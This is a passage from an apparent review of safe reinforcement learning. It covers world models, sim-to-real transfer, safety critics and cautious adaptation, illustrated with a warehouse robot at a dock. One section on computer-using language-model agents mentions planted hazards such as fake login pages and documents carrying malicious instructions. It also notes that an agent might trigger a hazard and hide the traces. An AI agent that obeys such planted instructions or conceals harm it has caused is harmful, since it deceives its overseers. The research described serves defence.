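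A further test supports this. The researchers checked whether the five agents could at least predict a fall in time to call a person. The warning signal combined the agents' average value estimate with the amount of disagreement among their estimates. Falls one step ahead were much easier to predict than falls ten steps ahead, but a one-step warning is too late for a person to help if the agent is already in mid-air. Including the disagreement improved the one-step predictions of agents that had trained on 10 levels, but it helped less at longer range or after training on more levels.

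More variety may solve the problem for simple worlds. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents trained on 10,000 grids generalised perfectly to similar ones. But every test grid contained the same kind of danger as the training grids, so none of these experiments shows that an agent can learn about lava and then avoid a cliff.

### Simulators that the agent learns

The simulators described so far had to be written by people. A model-based agent instead learns one from data, and researchers call the result a world model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to psychology. In 1943 Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it before acting. In 1948 Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

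*SafeDojo* (2026) describes the use of a world model to train a robot arm that has to handle objects without touching the obstacles around them. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action model, and the world model is a video generator that predicts what the camera will see after each short sequence of movements. During reinforcement learning, the policy practises entirely inside the generated video:

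1. The policy proposes 16 different attempts at the same task.
2. The world model generates a video of each one.
3. One network judges from the frames how well the task is going. Another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.
4. The policy shifts towards attempts that scored well on the task and away from those with a high risk of contact. A multiplier sets the weight on the risk.

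The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each kind of method completed without a collision. The training layouts had obstacles near the target object, while the unfamiliar layouts had them further away but in the arm's path.

| Method | Familiar layouts | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free demonstrations only | 39.00 | 43.38 |
| Demonstrations plus a safety filter | 28.50 | 30.50 |
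| Reinforcement learning with a cost limit, no world model | 45.00 | 49.50 |
| Best world-model method without a safety constraint | 44.88 | 46.12 |
| SafeDojo | 53.25 | 49.62 |

SafeDojo clearly led in the familiar layouts, but in the unfamiliar ones it had practically no lead over the best method without a world model. It completed 64.5 per cent of tasks in the familiar layouts when collisions were allowed, and about one in six of those successes involved hitting something. On a physical arm, it completed 70 per cent of attempts at five tasks without a collision. This was the best result of the methods compared, but the number of trials was modest.

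The physical arm supplied only 50 safe demonstrations per task and no collisions, so in that sense it learned to avoid accidents it had never had. But the world model and the contact estimator had already trained on 750 recorded collisions for each group of four tasks, all from a conventional simulator. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learned model can carry knowledge of known accidents into new practice, but not that it can predict a kind of accident missing from its data.

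The contact estimator also made little use of the predicted future. It normally worked from the current situation and the proposed movements. When it also received the world model's predictions of the next few states, in a smaller test on one task, safe completions rose only from 48 to 50 per cent and total completions fell from 60 to 58 per cent. With the predictions alone, safe completions dropped to 36 per cent. The researchers suspect that errors in the predictions add up. If so, the method would be most limited for catastrophes that an agent sets in motion many steps in advance, since these require the longest predictions.

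### Practice computers for language-model agents

A language-model agent that works on a computer can delete files, send money or publish private data. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that such agents should practise in simulations because training on real accounts puts people's privacy and property at risk. But realistic simulations are hard to build. Programmers can't easily reproduce a complicated website without its source code, and a video model needs high resolution to support precise mouse movements.

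A language model can simulate the software an agent uses. The agent issues a command, and the model writes the response that the real program would probably have given. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, use these simulated responses for reinforcement learning without building a real environment. *CM2* (2026) describes simulation by language models as the dominant approach to training agents that use tools. Its examples include a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates more than 20,000 tools, and ToolEmu, a simulated environment for finding risky behaviour.

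What the agent learns can only be as good as the simulated response. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models, and LeCun argues that the usual kind can't have them in principle. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a language model to predict how environments respond raised its accuracy on a set of command-line tasks from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, though it still got more than one response in five wrong. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that changing one setting on a mail server wouldn't be enough, and changed another one instead.

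Errors do more damage when an agent uses the simulator to choose its actions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests this in the board game Diplomacy, where the outcome of a move depends on what the other players do. An agent proposed several moves, a language model predicted the position after each, and the agent picked the best. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, giving the agent more moves to compare raised the predicted benefit but not the real one. The agent was presumably picking the moves the model overrated most. Training could go wrong in the same way. If a simulated computer sometimes leaves out the harm a command would do, an agent trained there to maximize reward may learn to prefer that command.

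*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common error of this kind, in which the language model's responses contradict what has already happened. The system uses a simulated computer that exists only as text. A language model generates the computer's responses, but an ordinary program keeps a record of every file and window, so a deleted file stays deleted. An agent works through risky tasks on this computer, and the system uses written security rules to find and correct unsafe steps in the agent's reasoning. Another model is trained on these corrections. It then reads the reasoning of an agent on a real computer, together with a screenshot, and rewrites unsafe reasoning before the agent acts.

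The corrector reduced the share of unsafe results from ByteDance's agent UI-TARS from 66.5 to 13.0 per cent, although the corrector had learned from text and the agent worked from images. A competing guard only reduced the share to 53.9 per cent. Like a shield, the corrector has to stay in place, because the agent has learned nothing. A 13 per cent unsafe rate is also far too high for anything that must not happen even once.

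Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, try to train the agent itself. They take ordinary desktop tasks and plant hazards in them, such as deceptive pop-ups, fake login pages and documents with malicious instructions. Each task remains solvable without triggering the hazard. The system checks for harm after every step, because an agent could otherwise trigger a hazard, clean up afterwards and leave the computer looking untouched. The score for a run is

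(task completed, from 0 to 1) × (1 if the agent triggered no hazard, otherwise 0),

so an agent gains nothing by finishing the job unsafely or by giving up.

Training for task success alone made the agent more capable but didn't teach it to avoid attacks reliably. Kang and colleagues then trained it to imitate a mixture of ordinary successes, runs in which an agent worked around a hazard, and refusals of harmful requests. After this, the agent avoided 66.3 per cent of attacks in a separate safety test and completed 49.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. Further reinforcement learning raised task completion to 54.2 per cent, but attack avoidance fell to 64.3 per cent.

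Most of the safety gain came from the examples of refusal. The reinforcement learning used only ordinary tasks, without planted hazards, so the agent did not learn safety from its own simulated disasters. The experiment therefore leaves open how much an agent would gain from triggering the hazards itself and losing the reward.

An agent can also use a simulator after training to check a command before carrying it out. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a world model predicts the consequences of each proposed action, and its output determines whether the agent carries out, revises or replaces the action. Such a check could catch an irreversible mistake that never came up in training. However, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) finds that many language-model agents tend not to consult a world model even when it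 would improve their predictions. Designers would probably have to make the check compulsory, as with a safety filter.

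## Carrying the avoidance from simulation to the real system

In its simulator, the delivery robot brakes at 1 m/s². At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.425 metres to stop, including the 0.3 metres it covers before the brakes take effect. Suppose the real floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s². Its stopping distance grows to 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 0.5) = 2.55 metres. If it starts to brake 1.425 metres from the edge, as it learned to do in simulation, it drives off the dock at about 1.06 m/s.

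Researchers call the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave the simulation-to-reality gap. A much smaller gap would still cause a fall. With brakes that achieve 0.9 m/s², the robot needs 1.55 metres to stop and goes over the edge at about 0.47 m/s. Braking early would prevent the fall in either case, but it wastes time, so training for reward tends to make the policy brake as late as the simulator allows. A policy with a perfect record in simulation can therefore fail on its first real trip.

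### How small errors add up

In a long task, many small errors can add up to a large one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a formula for the most that a policy's expected cost can differ between the simulator and reality:

c/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γε/(1 − γ)).

Here c is the highest possible cost per step and γ is the discount factor for costs. ε₀ measures how much the starting conditions differ between the simulator and reality. ε measures how much the outcome of a single step differs. It is the largest difference between an event's probability in the simulator and in reality, averaged over the steps the policy takes in simulation. If c is 1, γ is 0.99 and the starting conditions are identical, an ε of 0.001 allows the expected cost to differ by up to 9.9. The limits on expected cost in Tangri and Calliess's experiments were between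 1.4 and 8, so in the worst case a mismatch that small could make the real cost exceed any of these limits.

One common source of mismatch is that simulators simplify. A designer may train a drone as if it tilted to any angle the moment the policy commanded it, because this is faster to simulate, whereas a real drone needs time to turn. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this can cost. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, then it stays safe in the full system with probability at least

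1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The last term is the error the simplification can add. e₀ is the initial difference between the commanded angle and the real one, D is an upper limit on the total change in the commands over the run, and β is how much each change adds to the error. L is how strongly an error in the angle affects where the drone goes. α is the share of the error that remains after each step. If half of it remains, dividing by 1 − α doubles the term, and if nine-tenths remains, it makes the term ten times as large. A designer who can estimate these numbers can compensate by requiring a smaller δ in training.

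Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy to fly to a point on the edge of a forbidden zone, so that any overshoot counted as a failure. They then tested it in a more complete simulation with many low-level controllers, using 100 starting positions for each. The drone entered the forbidden zone only with controllers that were both slow and prone to overshooting. This result is consistent with the direction of the theorem, but the experiment didn't measure how close the bound is to the true risk.

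### Training across many simulators

If nobody knows exactly how the real floor behaves, the designer can train the robot on many simulated floors. Domain randomisation draws the simulator's properties at random from chosen ranges at the start of each episode and trains a single policy to cope with all of them. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot, they randomised friction, pushes to its body, and errors in its estimates of its joint angles and centre of mass. For a drone, they randomised thrust, drag and several delays.

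Domain randomisation usually optimises an average over the simulators, and an average can hide a failure. Suppose one simulated floor in 100 is wet, with braking at 0.5 m/s², and the rest are dry. A policy that starts to brake at 1.425 metres fails on every wet floor, but its overall failure rate is only 1 per cent. It would meet a designer's limit of 1 per cent, yet if the company's real floor is wet, the robot falls the first time it approaches the edge at full speed.

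Robust methods use the worst case instead of the average, so the policy has to stay within its cost limit in every simulator in a stated set. If braking could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 m/s², the robot would have to start braking 2.55 metres from the edge on every floor, and on a dry floor it would stop more than a metre short. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) pursues this kind of robustness for agents trained under a cost limit, to keep them safe when the dynamics change after transfer.

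*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a middle way by penalising actions whose outcome differs from one simulator to another. The training procedure works as follows:

1. It creates several versions of the simulator with different properties.
2. For the states the policy visits, it compares what the different versions predict will happen next.
3. It adds λ times the amount of disagreement to the ordinary cost, where λ is a number the designer chooses.
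4. It trains the policy to earn reward while keeping this increased cost within the limit.

On the dock, the simulator versions would make the same predictions for a robot rolling at a steady speed but different ones for hard braking. After one second of braking from 1.5 m/s, the robot would be moving at 0.5 m/s on a dry floor and 1 m/s on a wet one. The robot would therefore learn to avoid situations where it has to brake hard. The drawback is that the penalty applies wherever the predictions differ, even in the middle of an empty warehouse.

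In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) compared several of these approaches on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10. In the other, a self-driving car followed a human-driven vehicle, with a cost limit of 20. They moved each trained policy to 64 new simulated environments that stood in for reality.

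| Training method | Hazard task: cost in training | Hazard task: cost after transfer | Hazard task: reward after transfer | Driving task: cost after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 9.70 | 29.62 | 91.43 | 30.98 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.63 | 35.92 | 83.17 | 21.58 |
| Worst-case sensor errors | 9.76 | 24.07 | 12.90 | 27.80 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 | 43.44 | 18.53 |

In the hazard task, all four policies met the limit of 10 in training but exceeded it after transfer. Domain randomisation helped a good deal in the driving task but did slightly worse than no randomisation in the hazard task. Training against worst-case sensor errors gave little protection in either task, possibly because the new environments differed in other ways. SPiDR came much closer to the limits but earned less reward. Han and Feng report that its robot sometimes avoided hazards by stopping completely.

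SPiDR did better in Tangri and Calliess's tests, where it stayed within the cost limit in all three environments. But they tuned λ separately for each environment by trying several values in the target environment, and the values they chose ranged from 0.1 to 5. The method needs no real data once λ is right, but if finding λ takes trials in the real warehouse, some of those trials may end in falls.

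### Whether reality is in the range

The mathematical guarantees for these methods have the form "if reality lies within this range, the policy will be safe". A proof can establish this conditional statement, but not that reality lies within the range. Han and Feng explicitly assume that the real environment falls within the distribution of training environments. Tangri and Calliess note that SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure under an assumed set of differences and doesn't certify a particular policy in a particular building.

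Choosing a very wide range quickly makes the robot useless. If the range includes floors on which the robot brakes at only 0.25 m/s², it has to start braking 4.8 metres from the edge.

The better option is to collect evidence about the range. The company could test the brakes in the middle of the warehouse, far from the dock, with the floor wet and dry and the robot full and empty. If the slowest measured braking were 0.6 m/s², a range that started at 0.5 would have some support. The tests would not cover a floor with spilled oil, or brakes worn down by a year of use.

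*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds an intermediate stage for a similar reason. The agent first trains in a simulator, where it can fail without doing harm, and learns a safety filter along with its policy. It then keeps training with the filter in place in the "lab", a more realistic environment. The lab stage also yields a statistical guarantee of how well and how safely, at minimum, the policy should perform on average in environments it hasn't seen. The guarantee requires the lab environments to be a fair sample of the real ones. For a warehouse robot, the designer has to show that the practice warehouses resemble the customers' warehouses, which is easier to check than a claim about every possible floor.

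### Adapting cautiously after the move

A robot that can't distinguish wet floors from dry ones has to treat every floor as wet or risk falling on the wet ones. Han and Feng prove a simple version of this. Suppose two environments look the same to the agent, but one action is better by an amount x in the first and another action is better by x in the second. Then any policy that acts the same way in both loses at least x/2 in one of them, and more training doesn't help.

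The robot could find out which floor it is on by braking gently in an aisle. Slowing from 1.5 to 1 m/s takes half a second at 1 m/s² and a full second at 0.5 m/s², and both are harmless. An agent that adapts after the move can use such observations, as long as it is careful until it has enough of them.

Cautious adaptation, or CARL (2020), was an early method of this kind. The agent first learns a predictive model from a variety of training environments where catastrophes are allowed. In the new environment, it uses the model to predict where its plans would lead, rejects those with a high predicted risk of catastrophe, and updates the model with what it observes. Because it learned what catastrophes look like in the earlier environments, it can avoid them in the new one without having experienced them there. However, the safety of its early plans depends on how accurate the model's predictions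 are before it has data from the new environment.

Han and Feng's method is a more recent version of the same idea, though it does not plan ahead with a model. One network turns the agent's recent experiences into a short list of numbers that describes the current environment, and the policy uses this list when choosing actions. A second part estimates the whole distribution of future costs for each action, not just the average. When the agent has little experience of the new environment, it judges actions only by the highest costs in that distribution. As the description becomes more reliable, the agent considers more of the distribution and becomes less cautious.

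In the safety argument, an error in the description can raise the expected cost above its limit by at most K × e, where e is the average size of the error and K is how sensitive the cost is to it. The agent is safe if its caution lowers the expected cost by at least K × e. Han and Feng estimate all of these quantities in advance from simulations, so choosing the right amount of caution still depends on the simulators being representative.

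On the hazard task, the method had an average cost of 8.86 after transfer and was the only one to stay below the limit of 10. It also earned more reward than SPiDR, 49.59 compared with 43.44. On the driving task, its cost was 16.80, again the lowest. When Han and Feng removed the initial caution, the cost started above the limit and fell only as the agent gathered experience, which is good evidence that the caution helped.

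However, the theorem guarantees a suitable level of caution only after the agent has made a minimum number of observations. It doesn't cover the first moments in the new environment, when the agent has the least information and a single mistake could be a catastrophe. The method also assumes that the new environment stays the same. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work.

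### Certifying a new policy with old data

Suppose the company already has a robot that works safely but slowly. It trains a faster policy in simulation and wants to know whether the new policy is safe in the real warehouse before letting it drive there. Tangri and Calliess developed a method for this situation, called Dejavu:

1. The designers train a candidate policy in the simulator and then freeze it.
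2. The current policy continues to work in the real environment, and the system records its states, actions and costs.
3. The system reweights these records to estimate what the candidate would have cost.
4. It calculates an upper limit for the candidate's expected cost. If this is below the permitted cost, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the system collects more records, and it rejects the candidate once the data budget runs out or success looks unlikely.

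The reweighting relies on both policies choosing their actions partly at random. Suppose that at a certain distance from the edge, the current policy brakes 90 per cent of the time and coasts 10 per cent of the time, while the candidate would coast 20 per cent of the time. Each recorded instance of coasting then counts 0.2/0.1 = 2 times, and each of braking counts 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 times. The system multiplies these weights over the steps of a run. The simulator plays no part in the calculation, so a bad simulator can't make an unsafe candidate look safe. At worst, it produces candidates that fail the test or need a lot of data to pass it.

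The method works only if the current policy sometimes does what the candidate would do. If the current policy never coasts near the edge, its records contain no information about coasting there. Dejavu therefore assumes that the combined weight never exceeds a fixed value, which was about 2.72 in the experiments. If this held exactly, a fall could be at most 2.72 times as likely under the candidate as under the current policy. The same limit means that each candidate can differ only moderately from the policy it replaces.

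Designers would like to check the result as the data comes in and stop as soon as it is good enough, but with ordinary statistics, someone who checks often enough will eventually see a good result by luck. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets, run after run, that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The candidate passes if the money reaches 1/a. If the cost is in fact at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the probability that the money ever reaches 1/a is at most a. In the first test of their experiments, a was 0.01875, so the money had to reach about 53 units.

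A company will keep replacing its policies, and each test brings another chance of error. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total error probability for the lifetime of the system, 7.5 per cent in their experiments, and divide it among the tests. They release 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of this total for successive tests, and these fractions never add up to more than 1. If a candidate passes, its share carries over to the next test. They allow another 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Under their assumptions, the company then has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, however inaccurate the simulator is.

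They tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs on each. They report that it stayed within its permitted lifetime error probability on every task and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method with a similar statistical test was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the permitted error probability.

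This result is encouraging, but the "real" environments were also simulations, with differences such as stronger motors and a delay in the controls. The assumption about the weights also failed to some extent. The system cuts off any weight above the maximum, which makes the candidate look better than it is. On average, 80 to 98 per cent of the total weight remained, depending on the task, whereas the proof requires 100 per cent.

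Dejavu also limits only the expected cost, so in one task a running robot could exceed its speed limit repeatedly and still count as safe. The amount of data required is another obstacle. On that task, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps in the target environment, which would take about 53 hours at 50 decisions per second, the rate of Mestres and colleagues' humanoid. That is manageable for a warehouse, but a limit strict enough for falls from the dock would presumably require much more data. The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't change, so one based on data from a dry summer may not hold in a wet winter.

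### From simulation to physical robots

Some recent studies have moved policies to physical robots without any further training. Mestres and colleagues moved theirs to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer safety violations than with a standard algorithm. Violations included leaning too far or letting its body drop below 0.67 metres. The physical humanoid carried out the movements it had learned, and the drone avoided obstacles, including some that approached it, while staying inside its arena. These demonstrations show that the transfer can work, but not how often it fails, because Mestres and colleagues don't say how many physical trials they ran.

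Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, measured the gap in more detail. They trained a policy to fly a four-rotor drone past upright cylinders, using a simple simulator that ignored the delay between a command to rotate and the rotation. On 10,240 new test flights in the same simulator, the drone always reached its goal but entered a cylinder on about 45 flights (0.44 per cent).

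They then moved the policy to Gazebo, a second simulator with more realistic physics and a separate low-level controller, and flew 100 routes. The drone's deepest intrusion into a cylinder averaged 18.8 millimetres per flight, up from 0.1 millimetres in the first simulator, and reached 97.1 millimetres in the worst case. Its error in following the intended velocity rose by only 13 per cent, so someone checking only ordinary performance could easily have missed the loss of safety.

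Next they repeated a tenth of the routes with a physical drone, and it entered no cylinder. In a second, harder physical test, the drone flew a 12-leg circuit through a cluttered area whose narrowest gap was about a metre. It completed 11 legs without entering a cylinder and went up to 8 centimetres into one on the remaining leg. The drone did not crash, because the cylinders existed only in the policy's inputs and the objects in the room only roughly marked their positions.

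A drone could have hit a cylinder even on a flight counted as clean, because Tan and colleagues measured distance from the drone's centre of mass. A drone that passed a cylinder by one centimetre on this measure would have struck it with its rotors. The researchers suggest making the cylinders larger in training to compensate. A margin of 10 centimetres would cover the worst errors they saw both in Gazebo and on the physical drone, but it would narrow a one-metre gap between cylinders by 20 centimetres. Errors could also be larger than the worst in 100 simulated flights. In a separate simulated test with eight cylinders instead of four, one flight in 20 went at least 19.2 centimetres inside a cylinder.

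The drone also had unusually good information. A motion-capture system tracked its position, and the policy received the exact location and size of every cylinder. A delivery robot that relied on its own camera would also face a gap between simulated and real images.

### Blind spots

Randomisation can only vary properties that the simulator has. If the simulator treats a parked lorry as floor, every randomised version has the same error. Randomising the floor won't teach the robot that a lorry can drive away, and SPiDR will add no penalty, because every version predicts the same safe outcome when the robot boards the lorry. Matching predictions show only that the outcome doesn't depend on the properties the designer varied.

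A blind spot is a situation where the agent makes mistakes because its training left out a feature that matters in reality. The agent usually can't detect a blind spot itself. For example, its readings may be exactly the same for a lorry about to leave and a lorry parked for the night, even though a person on the dock can tell them apart immediately.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses human behaviour to find such situations. A person either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it. The agent may have a blind spot where the person acts differently. A single difference is weak evidence, because the person may just prefer another route. The evidence can also conflict. If the person boards the parked lorry but refuses to board the departing one, the agent receives opposite labels for two states it cannot tell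 apart.

The method therefore treats each label as unreliable and uses all of them together to estimate how likely a given state is to be a blind spot. It then trains a classifier on these estimates to recognise similar states that the person never commented on. When the agent later reaches a state with a high estimated probability of being a blind spot, it asks for help. In experiments on two tasks, the method predicted blind spots better than simpler alternatives, and the agent could use the predictions to decide when to ask.

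The robot can learn from a worker's refusal to board a departing lorry, without having to ride off the edge itself. But the method needs somebody to notice the danger and act on it while the system is recording. A worker can see a driver climb into the cab, but both the worker and the robot may miss worn brakes.

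## Letting the agent have small accidents

A small accident is a recoverable failure that does little harm but has the same cause as a catastrophe. For example, a robot with worn brakes might roll off a low kerb when it should have stopped, which gives it direct evidence of a fault that a worker could easily miss. Because small accidents happen on the real floor with the real brakes, they can reveal problems that neither the staff nor the simulator's designers knew about.

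### When a small failure is informative

Rolling off a kerb can teach the robot about the dock only under four conditions:

- The two failures have the same cause. The robot falls off a kerb or a dock because it brakes too late for the distance left. When it scrapes a shelf, the cause is more likely to be poor steering.
- The robot can recover. It has to be undamaged, and someone has to be able to put it back.
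- The robot can recognise what happened. It needs a sensor that registers the fall, and its observations have to show what the kerb and the dock have in common. A depth sensor measures a drop at both. A robot with only a colour camera might learn to avoid the yellow paint on the kerb.
- The harm grows smoothly with something the robot can vary, such as its speed or the height of the drop, so that mild cases give some indication of severe ones.

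*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, includes a simulated driving task that meets all four conditions. A car has to cross a maze that contains traps. It starts with 25 health points, loses one for every step it spends in a trap, and dies when none are left. In the main experiments, the car received a signal only when it died. In one variation, the researchers gave it 1,000 recorded steps before training, each labelled by whether the car was in a trap. The car then died much less often during training, having learned about death from events that were mostly harmless. But this is an easier case than the kerb and the dock, which are less alike, because dying in a trap is the same small accident repeated 25 times.

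### Scaling down the fall

A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 100-kilogram robot has 112.5 joules at 1.5 m/s and 4.5 joules at 0.3 m/s. Cutting the speed to a fifth therefore cuts the energy 25-fold, which makes a collision with a wall or a person much less harmful.

Slowing the robot down makes little difference to a fall from the dock. If the dock is 1.2 metres high, the drop adds 100 × 9.8 × 1.2 = 1,176 joules at any speed. A kerb 5 centimetres high adds only 49 joules. The table gives the total energy for each combination.

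| | At 0.3 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Off a 5 cm kerb | 54 joules | 162 joules |
| Off a 1.2 m dock | 1,181 joules | 1,289 joules |

The robot should therefore start at the kerb at low speed, but practising only there isn't enough. With the brakes described earlier, it needs only 10.5 centimetres to stop from 0.3 m/s. If it learned to brake 10.5 centimetres from any edge and then approached the dock at 1.5 m/s, it would go over at full speed, because it would travel 30 centimetres before the brakes took effect.

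Practising at two speeds helps only if the robot extrapolates correctly. It needs 30 centimetres to stop from 0.6 m/s. A straight line through the two results predicts 88.5 centimetres at 1.5 m/s, but the true distance is 142.5, because the braking part of the distance grows with the square of the speed. A robot that relied on the straight line would go off the dock at about 1 m/s. It could avoid this error by working up to full speed at the kerb, where even the fastest fall has about an eighth of the energy of a fall from the dock. It is better to scale down the height of the drop, which determines most of the harm, than the speed, because the robot has to practise at the speeds it will use at work to learn where to brake.

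### Estimating the risk of each action

The robot also needs a way to turn a few falls into a warning before the next one. Like the fear model in Intrinsic Fear, a safety critic estimates the risk of failure, but it rates individual actions and learns in much the same way as Q-learning. For each recorded step, its target is

c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if the agent has just failed and 0 otherwise, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own estimate for the next step. The estimate passes backwards from a failure to the actions that led to it, shrinking by a factor of γ each time. If γ is 0.9, an action that makes a fall certain 11 steps later gets a value of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. A robot that rejects anything above 0.3 would then have 11 steps' warning.

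The critic needs examples of failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes an early version with two phases. In the first, the agent explores widely and deliberately takes some unsafe actions, so that the critic learns to recognise them. In the second, the agent learns a new task with the critic's help. A warehouse robot could have its small accidents at kerbs during the first phase.

A new critic has seen few failures, so it may rate an untried action as safe simply because nothing has contradicted it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues correct for this by making the critic overestimate risk on purpose. The critic trains to minimise the sum of two terms:

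- α × (its average estimate for actions in the records − its average estimate for actions the current policy would choose)
- ½ × the average squared difference between its estimates and their targets

The first term raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy is likely to choose and lowers it for actions that the agent has already tried. The second keeps the estimates close to the data. An action that the policy is likely to choose but the agent has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. The number α sets the strength of the first term, and values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same results.

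The agent then uses the critic as a filter. It samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimated risk is at most

(1 − γ) × (χ − the recent failure rate),

where χ is the failure rate per episode that the designer allows. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If the agent has recently failed more often than χ allows, the limit is negative and normally no action passes. The agent makes up to 100 attempts to find an acceptable action, and if it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

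In five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing an upright block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, this method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe methods. It earned about as much reward as those methods, or more. But it still had quite a few failures early in training, even with χ set to zero. The researchers explain that the critic is inaccurate at that stage.

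Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after every update, but it guarantees little with the settings in their experiments. To keep the probability below χ in the worst case, the critic would have to overestimate risk by about 28, on a scale that they cap at 1. They also prove that if χ shrinks at the right rate, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Training for 100 times as long would then raise the limit on failures tenfold. That is a good result for small accidents, such as bumping against a kerb, but not for catastrophes, such as falling from a dock.

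### A second policy that takes over

Resampling works only if the agent's policy sometimes proposes a safe action, and a robot that has learned to hurry may only ever propose accelerating. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains two policies. The task policy is trained only to earn reward, and the recovery policy only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold.

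Before training began, the researchers staged failures. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to pull one block out from among others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random movements that were likely to knock something over. The critic and the recovery policy both learned from these recordings. The block task normally used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without any of this preparation.

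When the recovery policy takes over, the system credits the outcome to the action the task policy proposed, as some shields do. Without this step, the agent rarely completed the block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured success with the ratio

(completed tasks + 1) / (violations + 1).

In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. It was three times as high on a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The physical test is valuable because most work on safety critics has been done only in simulation, but it included just three runs per method. The ratio is also a poor measure for catastrophes, because an agent with 100 completed tasks and nine violations scores 10.1, almost as high as the 11 scored by an agent with ten completed tasks and no violations.

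In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the agent couldn't escape it because the warning came too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough. The researchers suggest that the system could call a person at that point, but this would help only where the danger develops slowly.

### Failures in related systems

The small accidents can happen to a different robot from the one that works at the dock. A company might already have records of other robots with different loads, tyres and brakes. The robots would all fall off the same edges, but each would have to brake at a different distance, so a critic trained on one could be wrong about another.

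Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, train a critic that adapts quickly to a new system. They use meta-learning, in which a network practises adapting:

1. The critic starts with a set of parameters and makes a small adjustment using the records of one system.
2. The training procedure measures how accurate the adjusted critic is for that system.
3. It repeats this for the other systems and changes the starting parameters so that the adjusted critics become more accurate.
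4. When a new system arrives, the critic adjusts to a small set of records from it. The new system then learns its task with the help of a recovery policy.

The method reduced violations in new simulated systems by up to half compared with earlier methods, and the agents did about as well at their tasks. It helped most with two running robots that had lost power in one joint. In the navigation tasks, it did only slightly better than a critic trained on all the records together, probably because the safe routes were similar in every system. The method's critic had trained only on faults that cut all power to a joint, but it also reduced violations in a robot whose joints kept 50 to 95 per cent of their power.

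These savings don't include the violations in the records themselves, which the table lists approximately.

| Task | Sets of records from related systems | Violations in each set | Violations in the new system's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | 20–25 | 680 | 15 |
| Second navigation task | 20–25 | 1,200 | 36 |
| Balancing a longer pole | 20 | 4,500 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner | 4 | 14,000 | 2,400 |
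| Four-legged runner | 3 | 113,000 | 11,200 |

The violation counts overstate the number of separate accidents. Each set for the four-legged runner covers only 400 episodes, so most of its violations must be successive steps of the same fall. Even so, the new systems had all violated the constraint before the critic adapted to them. The approach suits a company that already has accident logs, or one that can let cheap robots fall off kerbs. Luo and colleagues varied the power of the joints, the length of the pole and the response to commands, but never the severity of the accident. Their results therefore support transferring a lesson from one robot to another, but provide little evidence about whether lessons from small falls apply to large ones.

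### One rule for each kind of mistake

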